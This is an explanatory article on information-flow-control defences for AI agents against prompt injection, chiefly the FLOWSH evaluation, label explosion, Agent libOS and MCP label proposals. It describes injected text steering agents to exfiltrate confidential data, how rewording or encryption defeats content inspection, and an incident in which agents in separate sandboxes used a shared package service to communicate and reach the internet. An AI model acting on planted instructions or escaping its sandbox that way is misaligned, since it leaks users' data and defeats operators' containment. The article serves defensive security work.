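Suppose the office assistant runs a command that downloads a moving company's price list, then reads the payroll and a legal file. The user, finance and personnel may read the payroll, and the user, finance and the legal department may read the legal file. The price list is public but untrusted. The command's label is now "untrusted, readable by the user and finance". FLOWSH allowed the download because the command had not read anything confidential yet, but a second request to the moving company would need approval. Any report the command saves is also marked as readable only by the user and finance.

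FLOWSH blocks the second request whatever it contains, even if the address is ordinary. Rewording or encrypting the payroll defeats content inspection but doesn't get past this check.

### How FLOWSH performed

Kim and colleagues wrote 17 office and research tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar, and derived 19 attack cases from them. They also used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task and attack case three times under each of five defences. In the main comparison, an ideal approver who never makes mistakes answered every approval request.

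| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest sandbox: permits everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox: common sites only, some files protected | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox: no file writes, few sites | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simple IFC: treats all command output as untrusted and secret | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
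| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH came within 8 to 10 percentage points of the loosest sandbox and asked for far fewer approvals. But both the loosest sandbox and the standard one asked before every shell command, even read-only ones. Users of a product that already runs harmless-looking commands without asking would see a smaller drop in approvals, though they would be trusting a permission label for those commands.

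The 0.4 figure also makes FLOWSH look somewhat better than it should. For Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues labelled the task files as trusted and public, which left little confidential data to protect. The knowledge tasks are a better guide to office work, since 14 of the 17 involve confidential data.

Some tasks were lost because FLOWSH doesn't support features they needed. It ends every process when a command finishes, but 21 failed Terminal-Bench runs needed a process, such as a server, to keep running in the background. It also doesn't support communication between separate commands, or network traffic outside the standard connection type that its proxy handles. These gaps make FLOWSH less useful but not less safe, because the sandbox blocks what FLOWSH can't monitor. Shell calls took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the loosest sandbox, and whole tasks took 17%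 to 34% longer.

The second comparison had no approver, so FLOWSH blocked whatever it would otherwise have asked about. The attacks were harsher than real ones in that the attacker fully controlled the model's output as soon as the planted text reached the model. The results therefore don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists manipulation.

| Defence, with no approver | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attack runs that succeeded |
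|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple IFC | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The standard sandbox completed more tasks than FLOWSH and let through only one attack, which succeeded in all three runs. A company that could fix that flaw might prefer the sandbox. However, eight of the 19 attacks tried to send confidential data to a server the attacker controlled, which a list of approved sites is good at stopping, and none tried to send it to an attacker's account on an approved site.

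FLOWSH's losses without an approver were concentrated in one kind of task.

| Data the task needs | Completed with an approver | Completed without |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 (77.8%) | 6 of 27 (22.2%) |

The office assistant's normal work falls in the last row because it reads mail from strangers alongside the company's files. With IFC, such an agent can run unattended on the other three kinds of task, but on this one somebody still has to approve the exceptions.

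### The approver and the policy

A real approver would do worse than the one in the tests. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the planted text reached the model, FLOWSH's first request for approval was for the attack itself, so the user would see it before growing tired of prompts. But in Anthropic's study, even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. If FLOWSH's users were no more careful, they would approve about five out of six attacks. They may well be more careful, because FLOWSH can show them which destination would receive confidential data, which an ordinary prompt doesn't. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this helps.

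The policy they used also permits some leaks. It allows a request if the destination is an authorised reader *or* if everything the agent has read is trusted. The reasoning is that prompt injection requires untrusted data, so without any, a decision to send confidential data outside is probably what the user wanted. This rule, known as robust declassification, helps explain why tasks with trusted, confidential data needed no approvals. It would not have stopped an agent that had read only trusted files from publishing a private screenshot, as the coding agents in Glow's investigation did by mistake. A company can remove the second condition, but Kim and colleagues expect this would lead to more approval prompts and fewer completed tasks.

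The file rules in the tests protected only against damage. They kept untrusted data away from protected files but let the agent write confidential data anywhere in its working folder. If that folder synchronised with one a contractor could open, FLOWSH would save the payroll there without a prompt. The label would stay on the local file, but an ordinary synchronisation program doesn't check labels, so it would copy the file anyway. A company can configure FLOWSH to give a folder its own set of readers, and FLOWSH would then ask before saving the payroll there. Somebody would have to enter those readers and update them whenever the sharing changed.

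### One label for each site

FLOWSH gives each site a single label, so all of GitHub is either an authorised reader of the company's code or not. If GitHub is authorised, the agent can push private code to a stranger's public repository. Otherwise, every push to the company's own repository needs approval once the agent has read something untrusted. FLOWSH's data tracking therefore has the same problem as allowlists with services shared by many customers.

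Trust labels are coarse in the same way. In the tests, Kim and colleagues labelled everything that came from software package repositories as trusted, though anyone can publish on many of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, working in separate sandboxes, used a shared package service meant only to supply software to communicate with one another and reach the internet.

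Kim and colleagues suggest improving FLOWSH by taking into account which password or access key a request uses, since a key often determines which account the request can reach. They also suggest having it accept more detailed labels from sites the company trusts, which could label each response separately.

### Reader lists that someone has to write

IFC can enforce a reader list but can't check whether the list is right. Kim and colleagues wrote the lists by hand for each test task. One project folder, for instance, was readable by the user and the engineering group. Unlabelled files counted as untrusted and readable only by the user. This default is safe, but it would cause many prompts in a company that had labelled few of its files.

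FLOWSH prompts unnecessarily if the list omits a colleague who should be on it, and allows a leak without prompting if the list still includes a contractor who has left. Groups make such errors harder to notice, because a new member of "engineering" becomes an authorised reader of every file with that label. A company could copy the lists from its storage service, but any mistake in its sharing settings would then become policy. A folder accidentally opened to everyone would count as public, and FLOWSH would let the agent send its contents anywhere.

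### Label explosion

A join can only make a label more restrictive. Suppose a company has 64 employees and each document is readable by a random half of them. After the agent reads one document, 32 people on average may see its output. After three documents, 8 may see it, and after six, only 1. Real reader lists overlap more because colleagues share projects, so the set of permitted readers shrinks more slowly, but it never grows back by itself. In FLOWSH, the set ends at "readable only by the user". The agent can then keep working but needs approval to send almost anything.

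*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion" and argues that it defeats the purpose of tracking labels. Cautious tracking speeds it up. FLOWSH, for example, counts a file as read in full if a command opens it, and can mark a file as confidential because of something the command read after writing to that file.

One response is to divide the work among several agents, so that only some of them see sensitive data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model. The simulation generated more than 9,000 random tasks, each with 4 to 20 interdependent tool calls, and distributed the calls among 5 to 20 agents. Some calls introduced a "sensitive" label, which spread to every agent that received or passed on the data. The paper measured the share of calls that ended up with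 that label.

The share was lower when agents could send data directly to one another than when they had to route it through others. Using more agents also lowered it, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But linking every pair of agents directly takes 10 connections for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and a company has to monitor them all. Labels spread even with the best possible layout, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need *declassification*, a controlled way to relax a label. Their measure counts labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it shows which designs spread labels less but not how much work a real company would lose.

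Another response is to track influence more precisely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three research directions. Labels could record how much information an output carries about each source, rather than only whether it might carry any. Researchers could remove or change an input and measure whether the agent acts differently. They could also study the model's internal workings to see which inputs it used. The second direction uses the same comparison as the test for leaks, but it would require running the model many times, and an attacker might find an input whose influence the tests missed.

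Declassification is easier to build because it can rely on a person. An employee could confirm that the moving date may go to the moving company even though the agent found it in a confidential file. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let their agent ask for a general relaxation of a label, because whether private data may be released depends heavily on the situation. They preferred to ask about each action, which brings back some of the approval prompts that IFC was meant to remove.

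### A registry of sinks

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that last for weeks, write their own tools and start other agents. Zhang accepts that labels will pile up, and the software never drops one merely because the model seems not to have used the data. When a rule requires human approval for confidential data to leave, a person can approve a one-time release of one exact message to one destination. The release doesn't change the label, so the next message needs its own release.

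Agent libOS keeps its list of sinks in a registry that belongs to the computer's operator and that the model can't edit. Each entry gives a destination's level of trust and the most sensitive data it may receive. A destination that isn't in the registry counts as untrusted by default and may receive only data of normal sensitivity. If an action has several actual recipients, the software that carries it out must declare all of them. For example, if an agent's post to a page also goes to a mailing list, checking only the page isn't enough.

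This rule comes close to requiring a full list of the observers, O(a,e). But operators can declare only the recipients they know about. A developer who didn't know that Hugging Face published download counts would not have declared the public as a recipient. The registry can also become outdated. Agent libOS cancels a pending release if the operator edits the registry, but an employee who shares a folder with a contractor edits only the folder's settings. Agent libOS would detect that change only if the software for that storage service rechecked who could open the folder.

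In Zhang's evaluation, the complete system finished all 33 test tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks of each kind. Zhang says the results describe the configuration tested and are not rates to expect elsewhere. Agent libOS doesn't claim noninterference, and it can't stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

### Hints, contracts and labels computed at run time

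The Model Context Protocol maintainers ask whether any proposed new tool label is a hint or a contract. A hint helps a client decide and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract is useful only if it is true, and the maintainers want the software that authorises, transmits or runs the call to enforce it. "This tool cannot send data to outsiders" is a contract by that standard. A server's author can't make it true by setting a field, because it also depends on who can open the folder or read the log.

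Fixed labels still have a use in IFC. Kolluri and colleagues sort tools into those that take consequential actions, those that send data out and those that are always allowed. The label on a mail tool makes the software compare the recipients with those allowed to read the data before sending, so the decision can differ between the invoice and the payroll even though the label is the same. A wrong label is still dangerous, because the software skips this comparison for any tool marked "always allowed".

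Many tools have no label. *APPA* (2026) is designed to work with a mixture of labelled and unlabelled tools. Like FLOWSH, it intersects the reader sets of everything an agent has read. Data that arrives without a proper label can get one from an approved conversion step. A limit set in advance prevents a faulty classifier from marking a secret as public. The guarantee assumes that each conversion is at least as strict as a complete set of labels would have been, which someone still has to ensure.

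The MCP working group on labels has on its agenda whether servers should label each response as well as each tool, and whether software should compute some labels at run time instead of reading a fixed declaration. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a joint proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, based on gaps they found while running MCP in their own products. Companies that run both the client and the server don't have to wait for the standard, because MCP already lets them attach their own fields to a tool's description.

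Labels on responses would supply the information that FLOWSH's testers had to write by hand. A storage server records who can open each file, so it could return that list with the contents. Run-time labels would also help when a client saves data. Before saving a report, the client could get from the server a list of who could read it in the chosen folder, and compare that list with the report's authorised readers. Google's server already gives some of this information to clients that look it up separately.

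If the client accepts the answer without checking it, the label is still a hint, though a more current one. To turn it into a contract, the client could send the list of authorised readers with the report, and the storage service could refuse to save the report in a folder that anyone else can open. The service could also keep the list with the file and enforce it if an employee shares the folder a week later. Only the service can do that, since the agent's client is no longer involved by then. None of the systems described here requires this of outside services, and storage companies would have to let a restriction set by one employee's assistant override a folder's owner.
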